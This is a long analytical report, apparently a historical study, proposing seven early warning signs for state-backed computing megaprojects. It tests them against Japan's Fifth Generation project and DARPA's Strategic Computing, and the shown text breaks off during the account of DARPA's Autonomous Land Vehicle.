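# Early warning signs in large state-backed computing projects, from the Fifth Generation to today's AI compute programs

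## What counts as failure, and what counts as an early sign

A state-backed computing megaproject is a program in which a government funds one announced computing goal, sets a fixed term of years for reaching it, and spreads the work over many institutions, such as companies, universities and national laboratories. Governments have paid for such projects since the early Cold War, and only some reached their goals. The new round under way in December 2026 includes the Genesis Mission (a US Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI), Stargate (a data-centre venture led by OpenAI, with White House backing) and the AI gigafactories that the European Union plans. Anyone judging these projects from outside must do so before the results are in, and six older projects offer some evidence on what to look for.

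Three of the six have a reputation as failures:

- Japan's Fifth Generation project set out in 1982 to build parallel computers that reason by logical inference. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society, puts the cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years, or roughly $417 million in the conversion by Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.
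- Strategic Computing (1983 to 1993) was an attempt by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create "machine intelligence" for the armed forces, at a cost of about $1 billion.
- The Human Brain Project (2013 to 2023) was a European Union program to simulate the human brain on computers, announced at about €1 billion and closed after spending about €600 million.

The other three have a reputation as successes:

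- Japan's VLSI project (1976 to 1980) joined the government and five computer makers in developing ways to manufacture very dense chips, for about ¥70 billion, less than half of it public.
- SAGE (1950 to 1963) was the US Air Force's network of radars and computers for air defence, and common estimates of its cost start at about $8 billion.
- The US exascale program (2016 to 2024) aimed at computers that perform a billion billion calculations per second, with about $1.8 billion for research and software and more for the machines themselves.

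### Three tests of success

People who call a project a failure may mean that it missed its stated goal, that it left no useful by-products, or that the money would have done more good elsewhere. A project can fail in one of these senses but not another, as Strategic Computing did. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the main history of the program, concluded that it "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised" (quoted in Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*). Yet it produced DART, a planning system that the US military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. By Roland and Shiman's account, DART saved the Defense Department more than the whole program had cost.

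Gwern traces to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, the bolder claim that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. Reis had an interest in saying so, and Gwern adds that the figure could equally reflect how inefficient military logistics had been. Even if the true figure was much lower, Strategic Computing fails the first test and passes the second.

The third test is much harder to apply, because it needs an estimate of what the same money would have bought elsewhere. John Alic reviewed the Roland and Shiman book in 2003, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, and complained that the book doesn't show what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after. He also thought it impossible to say what would have happened if DARPA had kept to its original plan.

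Only the first test, whether a project met its stated goal, decides its score in the comparison of the six projects. The account of each project also covers by-products and value for money, but neither changes the score. The stated goal decides it because an outsider can copy the goal from the founding document on the first day and check it on the last. By-products have no such deadline, so almost any large program passes the second test given enough time. Ten years after Strategic Computing ended, Alic still thought it too early to look for many results in military procurement, where new systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. Gwern credits the program's clumsy robot vehicles as direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, the desert race that started the current self-driving car industry.

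Alic would object to this scoring. He writes that it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure" because the program had many loosely related aims, and some had to change as technical uncertainties were resolved. That is a fair point about the worth of the whole program. The first test also favours timid agencies, because a project that promises little can hardly miss its goals. So a project that scores as a failure may still have been worth paying for, and a sign that predicts failure in this sense predicts only a missed goal.

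### The seven signs

An early sign is something an outsider could have observed and dated within the first third of a project's planned duration. The idea comes from project management. In *The Importance of Early Warning Signs*, Kerzner and Zeitoun (2026) warn that companies can lose a project if they don't deal with such signs quickly. This report checks all six cases for the same seven signs.

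| Sign | Definition | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slipped milestone | A published target reached late or not at all | A published schedule, set beside the date of the demonstration or delivery |
| Replaced target | A stated goal that is dropped or redefined while the project goes on under the same name or budget | A revised plan or budget request, set beside the first one |
| Theory gap | A component the goal depends on that nobody has shown working at any scale, or that nobody knows how to specify | A review report or technical critique that names the component |
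| Overtaken hardware | Special-purpose machines whose advantage over ordinary commercial machines is shrinking | Benchmark results for both kinds of machine at two dates |
| No independent review | The people who run the project also judge its results and decide its next funding | The project's charter, and the names of whoever reviews it and signs off its money |
| Expert departure | Specialists the project needs leave it, refuse to join or protest in public | An open letter, a resignation, a published refusal |
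| No committed user | Nobody outside the project has promised money or staff to use what it makes | A search for purchase commitments or outside budget lines that finds none |

Some of these signs are easier to find in documents than others. Outsiders can identify a slipped milestone only if the project published its milestones. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the founding plan for DARPA's program, includes timelines in its appendices for the military applications and the technology beneath them. A project can look healthy on this sign simply because it published no dates to miss.

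Replaced targets raise a different difficulty, because research plans often allow for change. In 1983, DARPA's planners wrote that an underwater vehicle might turn out to be a better demonstration than the land vehicle they had chosen. A change to the stated goal counts as an early sign even if the plan allowed for it, but a change only to the method of reaching that goal does not.

A theory gap can mean that everyone can describe the missing part but nobody has built one, or that nobody can write down what the part should do. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, pointed to a gap of the second kind in an article that Computers and People (1985) reprinted from the *Communications of the ACM*. DARPA wanted machines that could cope with unexpected events in battle. They argued that this takes common sense, which draws on background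 knowledge in ways that nobody can list beforehand. A person giving a friend directions to the house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, but the friend copes with them anyway. An expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists, has only the rules that somebody thought to write.

The same article is a public protest, so it may also count towards expert departure if its authors are among the specialists the project needed. Because one document can count towards two signs, adding up signs as though each were separate evidence will exaggerate the case against a project.

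For overtaken hardware, the trend in relative speed matters more than the gap on any one day. If a special machine starts out ten times as fast as commercial machines, and they double in speed every two years while its design stays the same, it loses its lead after 2 × log₂(10) years, or about six and a half. That is well within a ten-year project. An outsider needs two benchmark comparisons, taken some time apart, to see this happening.

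Independent review and committed users are both easy to credit too generously. DARPA planned a senior review group for Strategic Computing, with members from the armed services, industry and universities, which would meet the program's managers every quarter. But the definition depends on who judges the results and decides the next round of funding, and an advisory group like this one may do neither. DARPA also reported in the plan that all three services had "expressed strong interest in close cooperation". A service can express interest without committing anything. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, asked for something closer to a commitment. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he often made funding depend on a particular service setting aside part of its own budget to continue the work.

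Several of the seven signs have counterparts in an older list. For *Early Warning Signs of IT Project Failure* (2006), Kappelman, McKeeman and Zhang collected 53 warning signs from the literature, their own experience and a panel of 19 experts, then had 55 experienced IT project managers rate each sign's importance from 1 to 7. Lack of support from top management rated highest, at 6.59. The signs closest to the seven scored lower: no written commitment from outside the project team (5.88), major changes of goal, scope or schedule just after the start (5.85), due dates missed in the first tenth of the schedule (5.54), and turnover of key staff (5.45). Having no documented milestones scored 6.30, which suggests that these managers worried more about having no schedule than about falling behind on one.

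Theory gap and overtaken hardware, two of the seven signs, are both technical, but Kappelman and colleagues hold that IT projects "almost never fail because of technical causes". The managers in their study ranked the use of custom or beta hardware and software 51st out of 53. There are two reasons to keep both signs anyway. First, an ordinary IT project installs technology that mostly exists, whereas a megaproject often has to invent it. Second, Gwern argues that the people running Strategic Computing had little to do with its failures, and that expert systems and robot vehicles fell short because they were hard to build or needed computing power that did not exist yet.

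The other reason is that the ratings are opinions. Kappelman and colleagues did not check whether failed projects had shown the signs more often than successful ones. *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects* (Williams, Klakegg and colleagues, 2012) says that project professionals are not good at detecting such signs.

### Where the first third ends

A sign counts as early only if it appears in the first third of a program's planned duration. DARPA dated its ten-year Strategic Computing plan 28 October 1983, so the first third ended three years and four months later, at the end of February 1987. After about 1990, Strategic Computing disappeared into a wider federal program for supercomputers and networks, which Issues in Science and Technology calls "a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence". That would be a striking example of a replaced target, but it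 came about three years too late to count as an early sign.

Kappelman and colleagues counted only signs that appeared in the first 20 percent of the initial schedule, which for Strategic Computing would mean by October 1985. Their managers worked inside the projects and could read internal status reports. Outsiders have to wait for publications, hearings and public demonstrations, so this report uses the first third of the schedule, which leaves time for some of these to appear. The drawback is that more money is spent before the cutoff. DARPA budgeted $295 million for fiscal years 1984 to 1986, all of which fall before it. If spending followed the plan, that was nearly three-tenths of the eventual $1 billion.

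The cutoff for an early sign is the end of the first third of a project's planned duration, not its actual duration, because an extension would otherwise move the cutoff later. Planned duration can still be disputed. DARPA estimated costs for only the first five years, at about $600 million, so Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described a five-year program. On that reading, the first third ended in mid-1985. Their article, first published in February 1985, meets the cutoff either way, but an event in 1986 would miss it if the program was planned for five years.

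### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who looks for early signs in a finished project already knows how it ended. Haji Kazemi, Andersen and Krane, in *A Review on Possible Approaches for Detecting Early Warning Signs in Projects*, note that the signs of a failure often look so obvious afterwards that it is hard to see why nobody acted on them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on this effect in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

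Fischhoff gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, which was false for most of them. On average, students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average chance given to a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. In all 24 comparisons across several events, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, and being told roughly doubled the odds they gave it.

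Fischhoff also asked students how relevant each fact in the account was, and this result matters more for warning signs. Their ratings depended on which outcome they believed. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

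Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect in 2021 with 890 participants, but the register lists the other two, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, as failed.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the precaution against it is easy to take. Every sign has to rest on a document or event dated before the cutoff. Dating alone does not solve the problem Fischhoff found with judging relevance, because anyone who lists seven signs today knows how the six projects ended, and that knowledge has shaped the list.

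The other danger is studying only failures. Someone who does this will find slipped milestones and angry experts in most of them and conclude that these foretell failure, without checking how often they also appear in successes. Suppose half of all megaprojects fail, and a certain sign appears in nine out of ten failures but also in eight out of ten successes. Then 9 in 17 projects with the sign fail, or 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent rate for all megaprojects.

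Cost overruns are probably a poor predictor of whether a project will reach its goal, because they are so common. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, published in strategy+business, cites figures from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner in which the average megaproject exceeds its budget by 62 percent. Overruns are therefore not among the seven signs.

Choosing cases by their outcome can badly distort a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded comparative politics studies on cases picked without regard to outcome, and got different results for all three.

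Including successes makes two kinds of error visible: false alarms, where an early sign appeared in a project that later succeeded, and missed warnings, where the sign was absent from a project that later failed. But the six cases were chosen by outcome, three failures and three successes, so they cannot show how often megaprojects fail. They can show only whether a sign appeared more often in one group than in the other.

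## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1993

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project and set up a laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), in Tokyo to run it. The name follows from four earlier generations of computers, classified by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that hold a great many circuits. Fifth-generation machines would use the same dense chips as the fourth, but many processors would work on one problem together, and their basic operation would be a step of logical reasoning rather than arithmetic.

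MITI announced the project to foreign researchers in October 1981, and its ambitions were very broad. Gaines's 1984 survey, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes Moto-oka, the Tokyo University professor who chaired ICOT's main committee, as predicting that the systems' intelligence would "match that of a human being". People would speak to the machines in ordinary language. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) reports that the software specifications also called for programming tools that people without specialist knowledge could use.

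The project also had a measurable goal, which was to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. Kahaner (1993) reports this goal in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, based on an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre.

### Logic programs and the ten-year plan

ICOT planned to write its software in logic programming languages, starting with Prolog, which came out of work by the computer scientists Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and the user runs it by asking a question:

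```
parent(aiko, ben).   parent(ben, chie).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
?- grandparent(aiko, Who).
```

The top line holds two facts: Aiko is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chie. The middle line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The ":-" means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". The last line is a query for a grandchild of Aiko.

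The programmer writes no instructions for finding the answer. Prolog matches the question to the rule, looks for a child of Aiko, finds Ben, looks for a child of Ben, and finds Chie. Each of these three matches is one logical inference, roughly comparable to one procedure call in an ordinary language. If Aiko had another child who was listed before Ben and had no children, Prolog would try that child first, fail, and go back to try Ben. Much of Prolog's appeal for artificial intelligence comes from this automatic search.

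MITI divided the ten years into three stages, and later added a year for evaluation and improvements. Furukawa's figures for each stage are these:

| Stage | Work | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial, fiscal 1982 to 1984 | Basic technologies | About ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate, fiscal 1985 to 1988 | Small and medium subsystems | About ¥22 billion |
| Final, fiscal 1989 to 1991 | Complete prototype | About ¥21 billion |
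| Added year, fiscal 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | About ¥3.6 billion |

The initial stage used 30 percent of the planned time but only about 15 percent of the ¥54 billion eventually spent, so a warning at the end of that stage would have come before most of the money was gone.

Nearly all of ICOT's researchers were on loan. Kazuhiro Fuchi, its research director, borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists from Japanese manufacturers, all of them under 35 and each for three years. Cusumano counts 50 researchers at the start and 90 in 1989. In earlier government projects, a small central staff had usually made the plans and contracted the work out to companies, but most of ICOT's research took place in shared laboratories. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judges this arrangement an effective answer to a labour market in which Japanese researchers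 seldom changed employers. Because the loans lasted three years, however, researchers left at about the time they had learned the field.

### How far chips alone could go

The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. A good Prolog system in the early 1980s ran at roughly 100,000, so the target required a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. ICOT's first machine had a target of 30,000.

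Better chips would supply some of the required speedup. Gaines reported in 1984 that the number of gates on a chip was doubling every 18 months. At that rate, it would double about 6.7 times in ten years, a roughly hundredfold increase. Generously assuming that speed kept pace with the number of gates, one processor would reach about 10 million inferences per second by 1992. Parallel processing had to supply the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

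At 10 million inferences per second each, 1,000 processors could in principle make 10 billion per second, so the machine would meet its target even if they spent 90 to 99 percent of their time idle or waiting for one another. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) and had little doubt that ICOT would manage it.

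The project was also at risk however competent ICOT was, because any company selling ordinary computers would get the same factor of 100 without paying for special hardware.

### Two gaps in the theory

McCarthy was right that ICOT would build its parallel machines, but running logic programs on them was harder than he expected. With the grandparent rule, if one processor looks for a child of Aiko and another looks for a child of that child, the second can't do much until the first has found the child. Processors could instead each follow a different child of Aiko, but then each needs its own record of which child Y stands for, and the machine has to manage all these records and discard the useless ones.

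Ueda's *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (1989) compared two approaches to parallelism. The system can extract it from ordinary logic programs, or programmers can use a new kind of language to describe separate processes and the messages between them. ICOT chose new languages. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, developed one of them, Concurrent Prolog, while visiting the institute and published it in 1983. Ueda, who worked at ICOT, later designed a simpler one, GHC, which became the core of KL1, the language of the project's parallel machines.

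All of these are committed-choice languages. Each rule begins with a test, called a guard, and the machine runs the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently drops the alternatives. This makes parallel execution far simpler, because no processor has to undo work that another has built on. However, these languages lack Prolog's automatic search. Suppose a program is looking for a grandchild of Aiko, who has two children, Ben and Dai, and only Dai has a child. Prolog tries Ben, fails, and goes back to try Dai. A committed-choice program that has chosen Ben cannot go back, so it misses the grandchild unless the programmer has written out the search by hand.

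ICOT seems to have meant this loss to be temporary. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) reads "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, as a sign that the designers hoped to recover Prolog's search later, and adds that KL1 kept its basic character to the end. *Insights from Oz*, slides on a later programming language, calls the combination of search and concurrency a major unsolved problem of the project. The slides credit the solution to AKL, a language that Sverker Janson and Seif Haridi produced in Sweden in 1991, a year before the project was due to end. Furukawa, by contrast, considered GHC the project's most important achievement, because once the language was fixed, one group could build hardware for it while another wrote the software.

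The other gap was between fast inference and understanding language. A machine that makes a billion inferences per second still reasons only from the facts and rules people have given it, and nobody knew how to write down what an ordinary person knows. Extra speed also adds little depth to a search with many choices at each step. If a program has to choose among ten possibilities each time, searching one step deeper takes ten times as long, so a machine 1,000 times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time.

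McCarthy's field was programs with common sense, and when he asked at ICOT who was working on it, the answer was "no-one". He wrote that common-sense knowledge and reasoning required discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance", and doubted that engineers on three-year loans were the right people to make them. A year and a half later, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made much the same complaint about DARPA's plans.

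ICOT's researchers built an experimental language-understanding system called DUALS, and a subsidiary project studied Japanese grammar and meaning for an electronic dictionary. Neither came close to the conversations the planners had described. Even Treleaven (1992), who assessed the project favorably in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, concedes that some estimates for speech processing were too ambitious.

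### What an outsider could see by July 1985

Counting ten years from April 1982, the first third of the project ended at the end of July 1985. By then the theory gap had been clearly described in public. McCarthy's 1983 review separated the part of the plan that would probably succeed from the part that probably would not. Gaines, who was more sympathetic, asked in 1984 whether the fifth generation was "being oversold" and would suffer a backlash like the one that hit artificial intelligence in the 1970s.

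The lack of a committed user was just as visible. Cusumano reports that MITI had expected manufacturers to share the cost, but they refused, and the budget ended up at half of what MITI had proposed. Eight companies eventually agreed to send researchers at the government's expense, but they did not promise to use the results. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had the contract to build the hardware, seemed to have much enthusiasm. The companies saw no immediate products in the research, and the shared laboratories made it hard for any one of them to use the money for its own work or get ahead of the others.

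Goals had also begun to narrow. In 1983 ICOT stated its objective as "knowledge processing systems", without specifying a level of performance, and by 1984 its short-term aim was to produce tools for its own researchers, chiefly a sequential machine and a parallel one. Compared with Moto-oka's talk of human intelligence, this is a replaced target, but a weak one, because nobody had withdrawn the larger goal and every long project needs tools first. In October 1989 ICOT showed a 16-processor machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reports Fuchi as saying that parallel processing and the related programming were now the main goal, and language comprehension was not. This is a clear replaced target, but it came four years too late to be an early sign. The move from Prolog to committed-choice languages began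 within the first third of the project, but it changed only the method.

Milestones gave little cause for alarm, so this warning sign is best scored as absent. ICOT had scheduled its sequential machine, the PSI, for December 1983, and it ran that month. Gaines also mentions a parallel machine due in late 1984, but no such machine appears in the later histories. This is weak evidence of a slip, because the date comes from a single survey and the ten-year plan left even medium-sized subsystems to the stage that began in 1985. The first firm report of delay is from 1989, when Cusumano found the hardware one or two years behind schedule.

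A lack of independent review, one of the warning signs, was partly present in the project. ICOT's main committee and three subcommittees set its policy, and Fuchi himself chaired the subcommittee on theory, so the people who ran the project also judged its direction. They did not control its funds, however. MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance, and *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT's own account, says that funding was to depend on what each stage achieved.

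Experts were not leaving the project. Specialists in logic programming, the people ICOT needed most, were glad to visit and help. The nearest case is McCarthy, who worked in exactly the field ICOT lacked, but he had never been part of the project and was reviewing a book about it.

The remaining sign, overtaken hardware, is a missed warning. An outsider could have worked out the danger from Gaines's 18-month doubling, but there were not yet two benchmark comparisons to show the lead shrinking, and ICOT's first machine had been running for only a year and a half. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* dates the clear shift from dedicated to general-purpose hardware to "since 1985", so the trend began just as the period for early signs ended.

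### Special machines against ordinary ones

ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT summary of its parallel inference machines, gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for one processor and about 250 million for the full 512-processor model. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, give 150 million logical inferences per second. Both totals are close to the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, and ICOT's figure comes from a tiny program that joins two lists, so neither is strong evidence of speed on large programs in which processors wait for each other. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, also accepted that ICOT had met the goal of 100 million. ICOT fell short of its planned 1,000 processors, as *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives a maximum of 512 for the largest of its five designs.

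Each processor was only three to six times as fast as the round early-1980s figure of 100,000 logical inferences per second, although a decade of chip progress might have made it 100 times as fast. Nearly all the gain came from using hundreds of processors together.

Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had caught up. In *1983–1993: The Wonder Years of Sequential Prolog Implementation*, Van Roy (1993) compared Prolog systems on five small benchmark programs and gave each system's speed as a multiple of Prolog's speed on a DEC-10, a large computer from 1977.

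| Prolog system | Machine | Hardware | Average speed (DEC-10 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESP (ICOT) | PSI-II, 1986 | Special | 16 |
| KCM-SEPIA (Munich) | KCM, 1989 | Special | 32 |
| Aquarius (Berkeley) | VLSI-BAM, 1991 | Special | 72 |
| Quintus 2.5 | SPARCstation 1+ | Ordinary | 12 |
| Aquarius | SPARCstation 1+ | Ordinary | 29 |
| Parma | MIPS R3230 | Ordinary | 140 |

Van Roy warns that results on such small programs show trends but do not carry over to large ones. ICOT's next model, the PSI-III, first ran near the end of 1990 at two to three times the speed of the PSI-II. That would put it between 32 and 48 on this scale, level with or a little above Aquarius on an ordinary workstation and far below Parma. In February 1991 Aquarius reached 1.1 million inferences per second on that workstation, about two to four times the speed of one processor in ICOT's parallel machine. The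 comparison is slightly unfair to ICOT, because KL1 does extra work to coordinate parallel processes, and a group of separate workstations is not equivalent to a single parallel machine.

Better software and heavier spending on mass-market chips had closed the gap. On the same SPARCstation 1+, the slowest Prolog system that Van Roy tested scored 3 and the fastest scored 29, about a tenfold difference. Stickel explains that a special-purpose processor can outperform a general-purpose one of the same age, but its makers must recover the development cost from a small market. Makers of a mass-market chip can spend far more on improving it, until it competes even at tasks it is poorly suited to.

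Measurements from outside ICOT show that the special machines' advantage was small. Researchers in Munich found that the Prolog features of their KCM machine raised its speed by a factor of 1.6, and a Berkeley group found a factor of 1.7 for its VLSI-BAM chip. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, they make up a factor of 1.6 in about 12 months and a factor of 1.7 in about 14. A delay of one or two years, such as Cusumano reported for ICOT's hardware in 1989, is enough to cancel an advantage of that size.

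Evaluators in 1992 disagreed on whether the project's special hardware still had a speed advantage. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) asked whether it made knowledge-based systems faster than general-purpose hardware did, and answered "NO". Stickel thought the special processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones, and noted that no comparable large parallel machine was yet on sale. But he also blamed the special processors for the machines' lack of commercial appeal. Mitsubishi shipped more than 500 PSI-II machines between 1987 and 1990, mostly to ICOT, and Cusumano found that few researchers outside the project used theirs.

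Software written for these machines ran poorly or not at all on anything else. ICOT spent two more years, until March 1995, mostly moving it to ordinary computers. *KLIC version 1* describes the result, a system that translates KL1 into C and runs it efficiently on standard UNIX machines.

### The dispute over whether it failed

The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", with many goals unmet and a technology that Japan's computer industry did not want. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints the story, along with Fuchi's remark that critics who had called the project reckless now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". Edward Feigenbaum's verdict is more telling because he had co-written the 1983 book, reviewed by McCarthy, that predicted substantial success. In 1993, Feigenbaum and Shrobe praised KL1 as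 an excellent system but found that the applications had never gone beyond demonstrations and the manufacturers had become disenchanted.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project should not be judged by commercial results. They say that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the international community, and got it. Other accounts support part of this argument. Furukawa writes that, while MITI was planning the project, officials were discussing a move away from catching up with foreign industry and towards contributing to world science. Shapiro described the goals similarly in 1982, after his visit, as original research with results open to other countries.

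The planners of the Fifth Generation project wanted both scientific prestige and an industrial lead. Creative Computing (1984) quotes them as saying that the work would foster creative technology "for our own computer industry" and give the country "bargaining power". MITI had also asked the manufacturers to help pay for the project, which suggests that it expected them to benefit. The project brought Japan scientific prestige but not an industrial lead.

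Even leaving commerce aside, the project failed to meet its stated goal. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, argues that the public mistook a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. But Moto-oka, the head of ICOT's main committee, had himself written about matching human intelligence. The plan also included a narrower target from the beginning, a fast parallel machine. This was the most measurable part of the project, and ICOT largely met it, so someone who counts only that target can fairly call the project a success. However, the planners wanted the machine so that computers could understand people and reason with knowledge, and they did not achieve this.

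The praise from foreign scientists in 1992 should be discounted somewhat. Much of it comes from a closed workshop that Fuchi chaired. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the foreign guests as researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. It also lists the six members of MITI's own evaluation group, three of whom worked for organisations that it names as participants. Shapiro, who was one of the guests, described the event in *Report* (1992) as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which one logic programmer after another stood up to praise ICOT and ask for it to be extended.

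Criticism from the same guests deserves more weight because they had good reason to be kind. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware was less important than the software in the long run, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications showed only that logic programming was practical, not that it was superior. He thought ICOT should have left applications to people who needed them. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credited the project with a major scientific impact but criticized MITI for putting basic research into a framework meant for industrial development, whose fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables made it hard to change direction.

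That criticism is relevant to the use of early warning signs in general. Firm milestones make a project easier for outsiders to check, but ICOT's schedule also kept it building special-purpose machines for years after the market had turned to general-purpose ones.

The claim that the project trained engineers is better supported than most claims about it. The New York Times credited it with training "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of them. If ICOT had between 50 and 90 researchers at a time and replaced them every three years, about 180 to 330 people passed through it in 11 years. Hundreds is therefore right for the institute itself, and thousands is possible only if the count includes staff at the manufacturers and universities who worked with it. Furukawa's summary of the plan does not list training among the goals, so it was a by-product, though a lasting one. Warren thought that engineers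 returning to their companies had brought a research culture into Japanese industry, and that Japanese computer scientists had much closer ties to colleagues abroad in 1992 than when the project began.

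## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983 to 1993

DARPA's managers used Japan's Fifth Generation project to sell Strategic Computing to Congress, although those who had visited Japan thought Japanese researchers were far behind. The managers admitted this to the historians Roland and Shiman. DARPA commissioned their 2002 book but withdrew its support before they had finished. It never gave them full access to its records, and many of their best documents came from the attics and garages of former staff. Roland and Shiman had little reason to flatter the agency, but they depended heavily on what participants chose to tell them.

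DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983 arranged the work as a pyramid. Shared services, such as computer networks and chip fabrication, were at the bottom. The next layers up were better chips, parallel computers that would use those chips, and four AI functions that would run on the computers: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Three military applications, one each for the Army, Navy and Air Force, were near the top.

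| Application | Intended user | Task | Computing required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | 10 to 100 billion instructions per second for vision |
| Pilot's Associate | Air force | Monitor the aircraft, revise the mission and advise the pilot | About 100 times the existing speed, just to monitor basic systems |
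| Battle Management | Navy | Assess enemy forces, simulate possible strikes and draft an operations plan | 10 billion instructions per second for an expert system with 20,000 rules |

The vehicle's vision system needed a computer 250 to 3,300 times as fast as those of the time, which ran 30 to 40 million instructions per second. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

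DARPA scheduled every layer and application through 1993 and made the schedules depend on one another. For example, a demonstration of the vehicle would need vision software by a certain date, and that software would need a new parallel computer by an earlier date.

### Kahn's research base and Cooper's deadlines

Robert Kahn, a networking pioneer who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the program. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, mainly for chips, parallel machines and AI. He believed all three fields were ready for rapid progress, and expected only one or two military applications to get properly under way within the six years. He liked to argue that asking researchers to say beforehand what they would produce was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

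Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space centre and wanted targets with dates. He knew from sounding out members of Congress that they would ask what the armed forces were getting for the money. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan around the applications. Conway was a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Kahn later agreed to supply the timelines, but only if the document named no authors.

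This rewriting reversed the logic of the pyramid. Kahn had expected better chips and computers to lead to uses that nobody could yet specify. In the new plan, the applications set the requirements for the AI functions, which set those for the computers, which set those for the chips.

Roland and Shiman think either approach can work alone but doubt the two could work together. DARPA started every layer at about the same time, so the engineers who built the applications needed parts that researchers had not yet invented. With a demonstration approaching, they could wait for the parts or buy what was already on the market.

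### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The land vehicle's engineers bought what was on the market. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. A different DARPA office was responsible for the vehicle's vision research. The first vision contract began in January 1985, MIT's did not begin until August, and three more followed in 1986.

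DARPA scheduled an extra demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned, so Martin Marietta had about nine months to get a vehicle onto the road.

Clint Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the vehicle, had made the schedule even harder. He asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, and then, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he compromised on targets they still thought were too difficult.

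Martin Marietta built a white box on eight wheels, 14 feet long, with a video camera at the front. It followed a road by repeating four steps:

1. The camera took a picture, and software from the University of Maryland searched it for the edges of the road.
2. From those edges, the software calculated a line of points along the middle of the road.
3. A second program compared this line with earlier ones. If the new line looked unreliable, the program replaced it with one based on stored data.
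4. The second program then plotted a path, and a third steered along it, using a gyroscopic compass and distance counters to correct the course.

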